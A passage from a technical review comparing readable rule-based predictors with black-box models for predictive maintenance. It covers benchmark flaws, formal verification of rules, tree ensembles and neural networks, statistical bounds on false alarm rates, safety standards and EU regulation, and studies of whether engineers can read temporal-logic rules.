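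Tian and colleagues used Case Western recordings at one load and one speed. They split the samples from each bearing state between training and testing, so both sets contained samples from the same damaged bearings. The 2.3-point difference therefore compares how well the methods recognise bearings they have already seen. A factory needs to recognise faults in new bearings, and the ranking could be different for those.

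### Rules for a bottle-cap machine

Rules suit ordinary factory sensor readings better than raw vibration data. Razgon and Mousavi (2020), in *Relaxed Rule-Based Learning for Automated Predictive Maintenance*, learned rules from more than a year of records from a machine that makes plastic bottle caps. They focused on the five most frequent alarms that stop the machine or shut it down. Each rule sets ranges for a few sensors. One requires a temperature between 49.6 and 50.1, a pressure between 0 and 0.8, and a third reading between −33.34 and 15.1.

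Separate-and-conquer, a common way to learn such rules, deletes the rows that each new rule covers before looking for the next rule, which can make later rules harder to find. Suppose an alarm occurs when A and B are both high, or when C and D are both high. After finding the first rule, the program deletes every row in which A and B are high, including those in which C and D are also high, which leaves fewer examples of the second pattern. Razgon and Mousavi keep all the rows and only require each new rule to cover at least one alarm that the earlier rules did not cover.

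| Method | Alarm rows caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Razgon and Mousavi's method | 97% | 0.01% |
| Separate-and-conquer | 92% | 0.1% |
| Decision tree with at most seven levels | 90% | 0.2% |

The new method's rules were also shorter, so a better search improved both accuracy and readability. An operator who tried only a standard decision tree might wrongly conclude that readable models do badly on this machine.

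The scores for all three methods are probably too high because Razgon and Mousavi divided the rows at random, so readings from the same stoppage could appear in both training and testing. A temperature range only half a degree wide may describe a single episode. The figures in the table are for alarms already in progress, although the results were similar when the rules were used to recognise the last one or two minutes before an alarm. The study included no tree ensemble or neural network, so it cannot show how much accuracy was lost by using rules instead.

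### Easy benchmarks and generous scores

Many other comparisons use public collections of time series with marked anomalies. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) summarises an argument by Wu and Keogh that most of the common collections contain anomalies so obvious that a simple rule or one line of code can find them. The criticised collections include the Yahoo data, on which *Argos* compared its rules with neural detectors. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about anomaly detection in general, that on current benchmarks a trivial program that only checks single measurements for extreme values is competitive with the best deep learning methods.

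The same trivial program fails, however, when normal points form a ring. Suppose two sensors at right angles track the centre of a rotating shaft as it moves in a circle. If both sensors fail and read zero, the shaft appears to be at the centre of the circle, where it never normally is. Zero is an ordinary value for each sensor on its own, so no limit on a single sensor can detect the fault. A benchmark without such cases makes threshold rules look as good as a neural network, even if they would miss these faults in service.

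Bad labels affect both kinds of predictor. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) notes that common benchmarks contain mislabelled and undetectable faults. According to *PaAno* (2026), some marked anomalies look the same as normal data, and some datasets are built on the assumption that an anomaly occurs only once or only at the end of a series. If anomalies occur only at the end, a predictor can score better by raising more alarms there, without learning anything about faults.

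Complicated neural networks lose much of their advantage over simple methods when researchers stop using point adjustment, a generous scoring method that credits a detector with a whole incident for a single hit. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) cites research finding that leading deep detectors effectively learn linear relationships that simple baselines can reproduce. Principal component analysis, one of the strongest simple methods, summarises all the sensors in a few weighted sums and measures how far a new reading departs from the usual pattern. But a weighted sum of 50 sensors is not a short rule, so these results weaken the case for deep networks without showing that short formulas are good enough.

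Newer scoring methods help only if researchers report their runs honestly. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether a detector that gives random scores can still do well. In a single run, it reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series under any measure. With the best of three runs, it reached that level on a quarter of the series under one measure, affiliation-F1. Results under measures based on precision and recall barely changed on most benchmarks. The ten-run average that Brunello and colleagues report is therefore more trustworthy than the best of five runs that *Argos* reports.

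### When a short rule costs accuracy

Studies that compare rules with ensembles on the same general-purpose data usually find that the rules are less accurate, and the gap tends to be larger for shorter rule sets. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that sets of ten rules taken from boosted trees had a median R² about 10% lower than that of the original ensembles. In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026), one rule learner averaged 79.2% accuracy with about 40 rules and 83.2% with 143.

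How a program finds rules can matter more than whether it uses them. *RCProb* (2026) describes a method that extracts about 15 rules from boosted trees. The rules had an average log loss of 0.494, compared with 0.424 for the boosted trees and 1.684 for a single decision tree. Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the single tree's high loss may reflect poorly estimated probabilities more than wrong classifications.

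On machine tools, Dhande and colleagues found a similar loss with a single tree of up to five levels. The boosted model that beat it had 100 trees of at most three levels each, so its advantage came from combining many simple trees, which a short rule cannot do.

A short rule also loses accuracy when its inputs don't include the right quantities. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (2025) explains that rules with simple thresholds need a carefully chosen set of informative inputs, and that without them it takes longer and more numerous rules to reach the same accuracy. The bearing results fit this explanation, since one condition on a power spectrum did what complicated formulas on the raw signal could not. The paper's method learns weighted sums of a few inputs and applies the thresholds to those sums. On ten datasets, it matched the accuracy of leading rule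 ensembles with much simpler models.

Some patterns remain difficult for rules to capture even with suitable inputs. In *What Comes Next and Why*, Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken (2026) trained rules to predict the next event in a sequence, using data that included records from a rolling mill. Their rules have the form "if A happened 1–43 days ago and B happened 2–21 days ago, C is likely next". They then froze the rules and trained a transformer to correct their predictions. The transformer fixed many errors and rarely overturned a right prediction, so the rules had missed patterns that a neural network could learn. The task was not fault detection, but an operator could use the same method to measure what its own rules miss.

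Changing operating conditions probably also reduce the accuracy of rules. Brunello and colleagues tested their engine formulas only on the part of C-MAPSS with a single sea-level condition, where a fixed limit on core speed can work. With six conditions, a speed that is normal in one may indicate a fault in another, so a rule may need a separate limit for each. An engineer can sometimes avoid this by subtracting each sensor's normal value for the current condition, so that one limit applies to all six.

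## What can be verified about a rule and about a black box

An operator might accept some loss of accuracy in return for guarantees about how a predictor behaves. Such a guarantee can concern three different claims:

- The program computes the rule correctly.
- The rule has a stated property, for example that additional errors never cancel an alarm.
- The rule is right about the machine, so its alarms come before real failures.

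An engineer can prove that a program correctly implements its rule, and that the rule has a stated property, without examining any disks. But showing that a drive with 20 uncorrectable errors is about to fail requires failure records, and even those can only make that conclusion probable.

The program for the disk formula about running time and uncorrectable errors is small enough to test completely. Its monitor needs to store only whether the error count has ever exceeded its limit and whether the alarm has already sounded. Each reading adds whether the hours are over the age limit and whether the errors are over theirs. An engineer can test all 16 combinations of these four facts. Rounding the age limit slightly doesn't change the alarms. A small controller might store the published limit of 28,101.679897568785 hours with an error of about a thousandth of an hour, but drives report whole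 hours, so any limit between 28,101 and 28,102 gives the same alarms.

### Formulas that no monitor can settle

After each reading, a monitor gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is violation if the formula would be false however the trace continued, satisfaction if it would be true however the trace continued, and undecided otherwise. Later readings therefore cannot change a verdict of violation or satisfaction.

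For some formulas, such as "eventually x stays positive forever", the monitor never reaches a verdict. After any finite number of readings, whatever their values, x could still stay positive from some point on, which would make the formula true, or keep turning negative, which would make it false.

Brunello and colleagues (2024) give an example closer to what an engineer would write: whenever x is positive, y is negative at some later time. A maintenance version might be "every overheating is eventually followed by cooling". A monitor can never report that this rule is violated, because the cooling may still come, or that it is satisfied, because the machine may overheat again. If cooling has to follow within ten minutes, the monitor can report a violation when ten minutes pass without it, but it still can't report satisfaction.

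A formula is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a verdict. Brunello and colleagues prove that this holds for every formula that consists of "always" or "eventually" applied to a past-only formula, meaning one that refers only to current and earlier readings. Their learning program produces only such formulas, so it can skip the monitorability test for each candidate, which can be slow to run. The restriction excludes little, since for readings without timestamps this form can express every STL property whose violation always shows after finitely many readings, and every STL property whose satisfaction always shows after finitely many readings.

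Monitorability is a limited guarantee because a monitor may never produce a verdict. The disk monitor's output can remain inconclusive for the whole life of a healthy drive, and it never confirms that a drive is sound.

### Why checking the trace so far is enough

A monitor's verdict applies to every possible continuation of the readings, and there are infinitely many. The main theorem in the 2025 paper by Brunello and colleagues reduces this to checking the readings already received. The theorem starts from a past-only formula, which refers only to current and earlier readings.

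- The monitor for "always ψ" reports a violation exactly when the trace so far violates "always ψ".
- The monitor for "eventually ψ" reports satisfaction exactly when the trace so far satisfies "eventually ψ".

To prove the result for "always ψ", first suppose that every continuation violates the formula. Then the trace so far also violates it, because adding no readings counts as a continuation. Conversely, if the trace so far violates the formula, then ψ is false at some reading i. Since ψ depends only on readings up to i, later readings cannot make it true there, so every continuation violates the formula. The result for "eventually" follows because "eventually ψ" is the negation of "always not ψ".

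The proof would fail if ψ could refer to the next reading, because the value of ψ at the latest reading would then depend on a measurement that does not exist yet.

Checking time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula, so checking a five-symbol formula against five years of daily disk readings takes about 9,000 steps. The classical method builds an automaton whose size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. It could have 2^(2^5), or about four billion, states for five symbols and 2^(2^6), or about 18 billion billion, for six. These are worst cases, and an automaton for the disk formula would need only a few states. The theorem matters most during learning, when the program evaluates huge numbers of random formulas and building an automaton for each would be impractical.

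How quickly a rule can be checked depends on the language it is written in. STL compares measurements with fixed limits, but an engineer may want to compare a measurement with its own earlier value. Ghorbel and Prabhu (2024), in *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)*, study an extension that can store such values. One of their formulas requires a signal to settle within 20% of the average of its values at two earlier events. With n readings and v stored values, a direct check considers about nᵛ⁺¹ combinations, which is a trillion for 10,000 readings and two values. Their faster method took about three minutes on a trace of that length, or about 17 minutes when it also calculated the robustness.

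An irrevocable verdict is final about whether the formula holds, but it can still be wrong about the machine. The six or so false alarms that the learned formulas raised in the disk test were as irrevocable as the correct alarms. Irrevocability can even make a false alarm worse. If a communication fault makes an old drive report 65,535 errors once, the formula stays violated after the counter returns to zero, and only a person can dismiss the alarm.

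### Three checks on the disk rule

An engineer can prove useful properties of the disk formula, "always (hours < 28,101.68 or historically (errors < 19.91))", with pencil and paper.

Suppose the pool also contains a copy of the formula with an error limit of 25. The copy raises an alarm only when a drive is over the age limit and has at some point shown at least 25 errors. Such a drive has also shown at least 19.91 errors, so the original formula has raised the alarm by then. The engineer can therefore delete the copy without losing or delaying any alarm.

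More errors can never cancel an alarm. The error count appears only in the comparison "errors < 19.91", and a higher count can never change that comparison from false to true. The operators "historically", "or" and "always" preserve this property, because making one of their parts false cannot make the whole formula true. The same reasoning applies to the running time.

Some learned rules raise an alarm at one error count but not at a higher one. If staff had removed the worst drives before they failed, a search might find the alarm condition "errors ≥ 20 and errors < 500". A drive that jumped from 19 errors to 600 between two readings would then cause no alarm. An engineer can spot the problem from the formula alone, because it sets both a lower and an upper limit on the error count.

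An engineer can also use robustness to tell how much measurement error would leave an alarm unchanged. The drive in the worked example, with 21 errors, violated the formula by 1.09 (1.086 with the unrounded error limit of 19.9136), so the alarm stands if each signal is misread by less than that. The error counter could read one too high without affecting the alarm, but not two too high. Four days earlier, the same drive was 1.68 hours short of triggering an alarm, so a clock running two hours fast would have raised it early.

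### Checking a whole pool of rules

Hundreds of formulas are too many to check by hand, but a solver can make similar checks automatically. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist. Raha and colleagues express the truth of a temporal formula as conditions in linear arithmetic, then use an SMT solver to search for formulas. A similar translation would let an engineer compare formulas that a program has already learned.

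To test whether rule B is redundant, the engineer first chooses a maximum trace length and creates one unknown for each signal at each reading. Two months of daily readings of 21 disk attributes give 1,281 unknowns. The engineer then adds the conditions under which each formula is true and uses a solver to search for a trace that violates B but no other rule in the pool. If the solver finds one, the trace shows what B contributes. If it proves that none exists, B is redundant for all traces up to that length.

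Comparing each rule with the whole pool can find redundancy that comparisons of pairs would miss. Suppose three rules raise alarms under these conditions:

- errors ≥ 20 and temperature ≥ 40
- errors ≥ 20 and temperature < 45
- errors ≥ 20

The two rules with a temperature limit together make the plain error rule redundant, because every temperature is either at least 40 or below 45. Neither rule does this by itself.

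The solver can also find contradictions. Each formula in the pool describes behaviour that a healthy machine should always show. If no trace satisfies all the formulas at once, every machine will eventually set off an alarm. A single rule can also contradict itself. For example, a rule that requires a temperature of at least 60 and below 50 never raises an alarm. In *CodeAD* and *Argos*, some rules suppress alarms. An engineer could use the solver to look for an input that triggers both an alarm rule and a suppressing rule, but would first have to translate the rules from Python functions into logic.

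These proofs depend on the assumptions the engineer gives the solver about the machine. For example, the solver can prove that the "historically" in the disk formula is unnecessary only if the engineer states that the error count never falls. If a firmware update resets the counter, the proof no longer applies.

### Proofs about tree ensembles

The same kind of solver can prove properties of models that nobody can read. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) checked models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, based on groundwater depth, distance to a free face such as a riverbank, slope, and strength of shaking. These models are of the same kind as those used for disks.

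Each tree becomes a nested "if … then … else" expression, and the ensemble's score is the sum of these expressions. A positive score means "sliding". To prove a requirement, the engineer uses the solver to search for an input that breaks it. One requirement is that the model never predicts sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. In a two-tree example, the first tree gives −0.1 or 0.05 for deep groundwater, and the second gives 0.2 near a free face and −0.3 elsewhere. The score can therefore reach 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, and the solver returns a site with that score, such as one with groundwater at 5.5 metres.

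The other requirements were that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, that the model never predicts sliding far from a free face under weak shaking, and that it never predicts sliding on flat ground under those same conditions. The flat-ground requirement follows from the one before it. Kumar tested gradient-boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, which are additive models whose curves an engineer can plot.

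| Model | Accuracy | Requirements proved |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | none |
| Boosted trees with one-directional effects for three inputs | 69.3% | shaking |
| Additive model | 80.1% | none |
| Additive model with one-directional effect of shaking | 70.5% | shaking |
| Additive model with one-directional effects for all inputs | 67.2% | shaking, distance, flat ground |

The boosted model had 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total, and the solver found a violation of each requirement within a second. In one case, stronger shaking lowered the predicted risk. A post-hoc explanation could easily have missed such problems. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model predicted a 91% chance of sliding, which violated the groundwater requirement, yet SHAP ranked groundwater as the least important of the four inputs.

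Proving that a requirement holds can take longer than finding a violation. To prove the shaking requirement for the constrained trees, the solver first compared two copies of the ensemble, which took 480 seconds. Kumar then checked each tree separately, which took 0.6 seconds in all. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, neither does their sum. Checking the trees separately can prove the requirement but not refute it, because the other trees may outweigh one whose output falls.

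The additive model is easier to read than the boosted trees, but it was harder for the solver to check. One query took 1,331 seconds (about 22 minutes) because the model's interaction tables alone turned into about 23,400 expressions.

An operator could use this method to check whether a disk ensemble ever lowers a drive's predicted risk when the drive's error count rises. The operator could also forbid this during training, as Kumar did for shaking, which would give the ensemble one of the disk formula's guarantees. In Kumar's data, the guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy, and none of the 33 models tested was both fully compliant and more than 80% accurate. The loss on disk data could be much smaller or larger.

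Meeting the requirements is also little evidence that a model is accurate. A model that always predicted "no sliding" would meet all four and be right at 58% of the sites. The requirements may also be imperfect, since only four of the 7,291 sites were far from a free face and had weak shaking, which is too few to test the distance requirement. The proofs cover only the stated input ranges, such as groundwater between 0.37 and 6.05 metres.

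In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), ensembles took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds to verify. The time depended mostly on the dataset and grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests. Kumar cites a method that can analyse how sensitive ensembles of up to 800 trees are to their inputs. The disk ensembles that Amer and Long trained had at most 427 trees, so some proofs about them may be feasible. However, they had 36 inputs instead of four, and nobody has reported such a proof for them.

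### Proofs about neural networks

Verifiers for neural networks usually start by calculating bounds. Suppose a tiny network estimates risk from a rescaled temperature x as

risk = x − max(0, 2x − 1),

and an engineer wants to prove that the risk stays above 0.25 for x between 0.4 and 0.6. The term max(0, 2x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2, so the risk lies between 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. This is not enough for a proof, because the calculation combines the lowest x with the highest value of the other term, and these never occur together. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.5. Below 0.5, the risk is between 0.4 and 0.5. Above it, the same calculation gives bounds of 0.3 and 0.6. Both parts stay above 0.25, which completes the proof.

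Each neuron of this kind may require another split, and each split can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Verifiers save time by computing tighter bounds, which avoid many splits, and by processing many cases at once on a graphics processor.

An annual competition tests tools that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) lists 13 tools. Verifiers can have bugs too, and a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer, compared with the 10 it earns for a correct proof or counterexample.

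One set of problems concerns predictive maintenance. The aerospace company Collins supplied three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from measurements taken during flight. The tools have to prove or refute three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate changes little when between two and 16 inputs shift by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when measurements shift by 5% to 20%.
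- If-then: whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimated life lies in a certain range.

The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, so each proof covers only inputs near one recorded flight, whereas the proof that more errors never cancel a disk alarm covers every possible trace. The if-then properties are closer to full coverage because they apply to whole ranges of inputs. A proved if-then property is in effect a readable rule that holds for the network within those ranges, but the network's behaviour outside them remains unknown.

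The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and recognises images. The problems set for it range from changing one pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. The transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, and the team that supplied them simplified the design to make verification possible. The tools have a time limit for each problem, so a network's presence in the competition does not mean that they can prove much about it. A failure predictor with a few dozen sensors is usually far smaller than the image network, but a useful property for it may cover a much wider range of inputs.

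A proof about a network may also not quite apply to the program that runs it. Many verifiers model the network's calculations as exact, whereas real programs round at every step. For inputs very close to a limit, the order of the calculations can change the answer. Ladner and colleagues therefore check each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample misses the output condition by at most 0.0001, they do not penalise the tool that produced it, but they also don't accept it as evidence that another tool's proof is wrong. For trees, Kumar similarly had to make the solver's version use the same 32-bit numbers as the original program and include a starting score that the software stores separately from the trees.

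### When rules are hard to explain

Rules lose some of their advantage when there are many of them. A decision list is a sequence of rules in which the first match decides the outcome. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) considers minimal explanations of a decision. An explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the outcome whatever the other inputs are, and it is minimal if no value can be left out.

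The rule that matched can include conditions that made no difference, as can a path through a decision tree. Suppose a machine is failing if A and B are both high, or if C and D are both high. A list translated from a decision tree might contain the rule "if A is high, B is low, C is high and D is high, the machine is failing". A technician who reads this rule might investigate A and B, although C and D alone guarantee the result.

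A program can find a minimal explanation of a single decision tree's prediction in polynomial time. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no program can do this for every decision list unless P = NP. Even deciding whether a list can produce a given outcome, such as "failing", is NP-complete, because earlier rules may already cover every input that a later rule would match. Unordered rule sets avoid this problem, but their minimal explanations are also hard to compute.

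*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the number of rules is small, a program can find even the smallest explanation efficiently, however many inputs there are. For ensembles that decide by majority vote, explanations can be hard to compute even if every member is a small tree or a short list of rules. So a pool of 1,000 formulas isn't guaranteed to have explanations that are easy to compute just because each formula is short.

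Solvers often do well in practice despite these results. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva learned 360 decision lists, each with between six and 2,055 rules, from 72 datasets. On a laptop, their program found every minimal explanation of every case within the 30-minute limit per list. Some explanations were long, averaging nearly 16 input values on one dataset.

An alarm is simpler to explain when it comes from a pool of alarm formulas than from a list, because any formula that raises the alarm is enough to explain it, even if a shorter explanation exists. Explaining why a machine did not cause an alarm requires checking every formula in the pool.

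When a trace violates a temporal formula, an engineer may also need to know which readings caused the violation. For *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* (2022), Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues worked with a satellite manufacturer whose traces averaged 438,224 records. Checking tools returned only "true" or "false", and engineers then had to search the trace for the reason. One requirement called for a spike less than 90° high and less than half a second wide. In the example trace, both spikes were too high and too wide, but a tool would also have returned "false" if there had been no spike. With the company's engineers, the researchers defined 34 possible causes of violations and wrote a program to look for them. It finished within a minute for 84% of the combinations of trace and requirement, and almost always found a cause in those cases.

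### What held-out machines can establish

Operators still need to know how often a predictor will be wrong, and for this they have to test it on held-out machines, which played no part in training. The statistics are the same for a rule and a black box. Suppose a predictor raises false alarms on k of n healthy held-out machines. The 95% upper confidence bound on its false alarm rate is the rate f at which k or fewer false alarms would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

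Σ C(n, i) × fⁱ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i machines from n. With no false alarms, this reduces to (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly f = 3/n. In the table, the false alarms are the approximate counts for the formulas that Brunello and colleagues learned. The last column gives the bound that a perfect result would have achieved.

| Test | Healthy machines | False alarms | Observed rate | Upper bound | Upper bound with no false alarms |
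|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | 23,313 | 6 | 0.026% | 0.051% | 0.013% |
| Engines | 61 | 3 | 4.9% | 12% | 4.8% |

The disk test is large enough to give a useful estimate of the false alarm rate. Even at the upper bound of that estimate, an operator would see about 12 false alarms alongside 40 correct ones, for a precision of 0.77 instead of 0.87. The engine test is much less informative, since the true false alarm rate could be more than twice the observed one. The recall estimate for disks is also imprecise because only 86 test drives failed. Catching 40 of them is consistent with a long-run recall of about 36% to 57%.

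The bound does not hold if the predictor was chosen using the same machines. The learning program accepted only disk formulas with no false alarms on the 11,423 healthy training drives, so a perfect score on those drives was certain. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if an engineer tries 20 predictors on the held-out machines and keeps the best. Dividing the 5% by 20 allows for this and, with no false alarms, raises the bound from about 3/n to about 6/n.

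This correction also gives short rules a small theoretical advantage. There are 2.1 million possible rules of the form "A ≥ a and B ≥ b" for two of 21 disk attributes, with 100 possible limits for each. If a program picks one that has no false alarms on the training drives, dividing the 5% by 2.1 million gives a bound of about 0.15% on its false-alarm rate, without any held-out drives. The same calculation is useless for a neural network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, because there are so many possible networks that the bound exceeds 100%. Researchers have better bounds for networks, but a held-out test is simpler and, with this many drives, gives a much tighter bound for both kinds of predictor.

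All these bounds assume that future machines resemble the tested ones and fail independently. The disk test's bound does not cover next year's drive model, and if the drives in one rack share a faulty fan, their false alarms may occur together. A proof about the formula holds for any drive, but it does not establish how many of the alarms will be right.

### What safety standards and EU rules require

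Functional-safety standards apply when people rely on a system to prevent harm, for example by shutting down an overheating reactor. A predictor that only helps to schedule repairs normally falls outside them. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a safety function that acts only when needed must fail less than one time in ten, and at the next level less than one time in 100. To demonstrate these rates with 95% confidence by testing alone, an operator would need the system to catch 29 real failures in a row for the lowest level and 299 for the next. The learned engine formulas missed about five of 39 unhealthy engines, so they could not serve as the only protection even at the lowest level.

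For software, IEC 61508 relies mainly on prescribed methods of specification, review and testing. A short rule suits this approach because the formula can serve as the specification and a reviewer can compare the code with it. The reviewer would still need the failure records to judge whether the formula is the right one. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at every safety integrity level except the lowest.

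Two newer documents, both from 2024, deal with machine learning directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI components by whether existing safety methods are sufficient, need additions or do not work. A short rule that is fixed after training would be a strong candidate for the existing methods, while a large network would probably need additional evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and calls for manufacturers to provide a safety argument that includes the training data and monitoring in service. Neither document prohibits black boxes or requires formal proof for every learned component.

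The EU's AI Act has no separate category for readable models. It excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a limit set by an engineer is not AI under the Act, but an identical limit that a program learned from failure records probably is. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure and of certain regulated products. The Act's introduction gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A program that only schedules disk replacements would probably not be high-risk.

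The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also state the accuracy in the instructions and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. A short rule makes this easier, but a provider can also try to comply with a well-documented black box. The Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but this right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure.

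The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Manufacturers should therefore take the dates from the current consolidated text, not the original.

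From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This requirement clearly covers a predictor that keeps retraining while it protects a worker from a press. It is less clear whether it covers a rule or network that engineers train once and then freeze. In both cases, coverage does not depend on whether anyone can read the model.

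## Whether engineers can read, check and correct the rules

An engineer who has to act on an alarm or correct a bad rule must understand the rule, although a solver can prove properties of a rule that nobody understands. Supporters of rules usually assume that engineers can understand them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable. None of the papers had tested this claim on people other than their authors.

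### One rule and a whole pool

The disk formula about running time and uncorrectable errors is one of many in its pool. In Brunello and colleagues' plots, the pools grow during training to tens of formulas for disks and hundreds for the engines and the chemical plant. At two minutes per formula, an engineer could read 50 in under two hours, but 300 would take ten hours and 1,000 more than four working days. The engineer would have to repeat this review after retraining.

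An engineer can explain an alarm with one formula, but may have to read the whole pool to judge whether it would catch a new kind of fault. The disk pool contains roughly one formula for each of the 40 or so failing drives it caught in the test. Because the program learns each formula from a single failing trace, a large pool is more like a list of past cases than a general description of how disks fail.

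A single formula can also be hard to read. This one is from the chemical plant, where D and C are two of the chemicals and the stripper is a column that purifies the product:

always (once, 187–188 readings ago (once, 22–180 readings before that (D feed valve ≥ stripper underflow)) and C in purge gas < 23.887858867109713)

The reader first has to add the two time windows. Together they mean "once between 209 and 368 readings ago", or about 10.5 to 18.4 hours ago at one reading every three minutes. A single operator could replace the two nested ones, apart from a small difference at the start of a run.

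The formula also compares a valve position with a flow, although the two have different units. The comparison presumably applies to the rescaled signals, but an engineer cannot see this from the formula.

Taken literally, the formula would also raise an alarm at the start of every run, healthy or not, because Brunello and colleagues define a "once" condition as false if its window reaches back beyond the first reading. The low false alarm rate on the plant suggests that the software handles this period differently.

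Brunello and colleagues suggest that the formula may check whether the plant received enough of chemical D to stay balanced. They acknowledge that a full understanding requires considerable knowledge of the process and that people unfamiliar with formal logic will need help to use their system.

### Limits with twelve decimals

The published disk formula has an age limit of 28,101.679897568785 hours, a figure given to less than four billionths of a second. A numerical optimiser produced these digits. The training data contains one reading a day from 148 failing drives, so it cannot determine the limit nearly so precisely. A reader might wrongly conclude that something changes inside a disk at that age.

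An engineer can find out how precise a limit is by moving it up and down until an alarm changes on the training data. Refitting the limit on many random resamples of the drives also gives a standard error, which measures how much the limit would vary from sample to sample. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) simplified a model of apartment prices by replacing each coefficient with a round number within a quarter of its standard error. The same criterion would allow an engineer to round the age limit to 28,100 hours if its standard error were 400 hours, or to 28,000 hours if its standard error were 4,000 hours.

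The engineer should then test the rounded rule on held-out machines, because even a small change can add or remove alarms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues rounded the coefficients to make them easier to read, but they did not test whether people understood the rounded model better.

### Why a rule is not a diagnosis

Because the C-MAPSS jet engine data are simulated, a learned rule can be compared with the true cause of failure, which is rarely possible. In the part of the data that Brunello and colleagues used, every engine fails because its high-pressure compressor deteriorates. Yet one of the learned rules raises an alarm when the core speed and the temperature behind the low-pressure compressor are both high. Neither condition causes the failure, although Brunello and colleagues write that high core speed "may contribute to a forthcoming failure". The rule can still predict failures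 because wear in one part of an engine affects speeds and temperatures elsewhere, but a mechanic who treated it as a diagnosis might inspect the wrong part.

Different rules can also fit the same data about equally well, as the Rashomon argument implies. If the core speed and two temperatures all rise as the compressor wears, the search can build a good rule from any of the three. If a rule leaves out a sensor, that is therefore no evidence that the sensor is irrelevant. Guidotti and colleagues treat causality as a separate property that must be checked separately, and they recommend comparing several equally accurate models. On a real machine, an engineer would have to inspect the part or run an experiment to establish the cause.

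### When retraining returns different rules

A rule learner is unstable if a small change in the data gives a very different set of rules. Suppose a decision tree's first test would misclassify 50 drives if it used reallocated sectors and 51 if it used read errors, so the program chooses reallocated sectors. If staff then correct the labels of two drives, the counts could change to 52 and 49. The retrained tree would start with read errors instead, and every test further down might change too. The predictions could stay almost the same, but engineers who knew the old tree would have to learn a new one. Genetic programming makes random choices, so it can return different rules even from identical data.

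*SIRUS* (2019) measures stability by training a model several times on different parts of the data and calculating the share of rules that each pair of models has in common. If one model has a rules, another has b rules, and s rules appear in both, a natural measure is

stability = 2s / (a + b).

Two models with 10 and 12 rules, four of them shared, would score 0.36. Rules count as shared only if their limits match, so "errors ≥ 19.91" and "errors ≥ 19.87" would count as different rules. *SIRUS* therefore divides each measurement into ten bins with equal numbers of cases and allows limits only at the bin boundaries. It then grows a random forest and keeps the rules that appear in many of its trees.

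On data from a semiconductor factory and 19 other public datasets, *SIRUS* produced much more stable rules than competing methods, with similar accuracy. But the ten bins would work badly for disk errors. Well over nine in ten drives have no errors, so every boundary would be at zero and the program could not learn a limit of 20 errors.

Brunello and colleagues report how much the F1 score varied over ten runs, but not how many formulas the runs had in common. An operator could check this, and also whether the pools from different runs raise alarms for the same machines. If they do, the differences between formulas are mainly an inconvenience to anyone reading them. Otherwise, whether a machine triggers an alarm depends partly on chance.

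### Experiments with temporal logic

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to judge rules, written as STL formulas, for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants could answer that a formula was valid (every plan that obeyed it would win the game), that no plan could obey it, or that some plan could obey it and still lose. Each participant judged 30 cases and on average answered 45% correctly. Half of the cases were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

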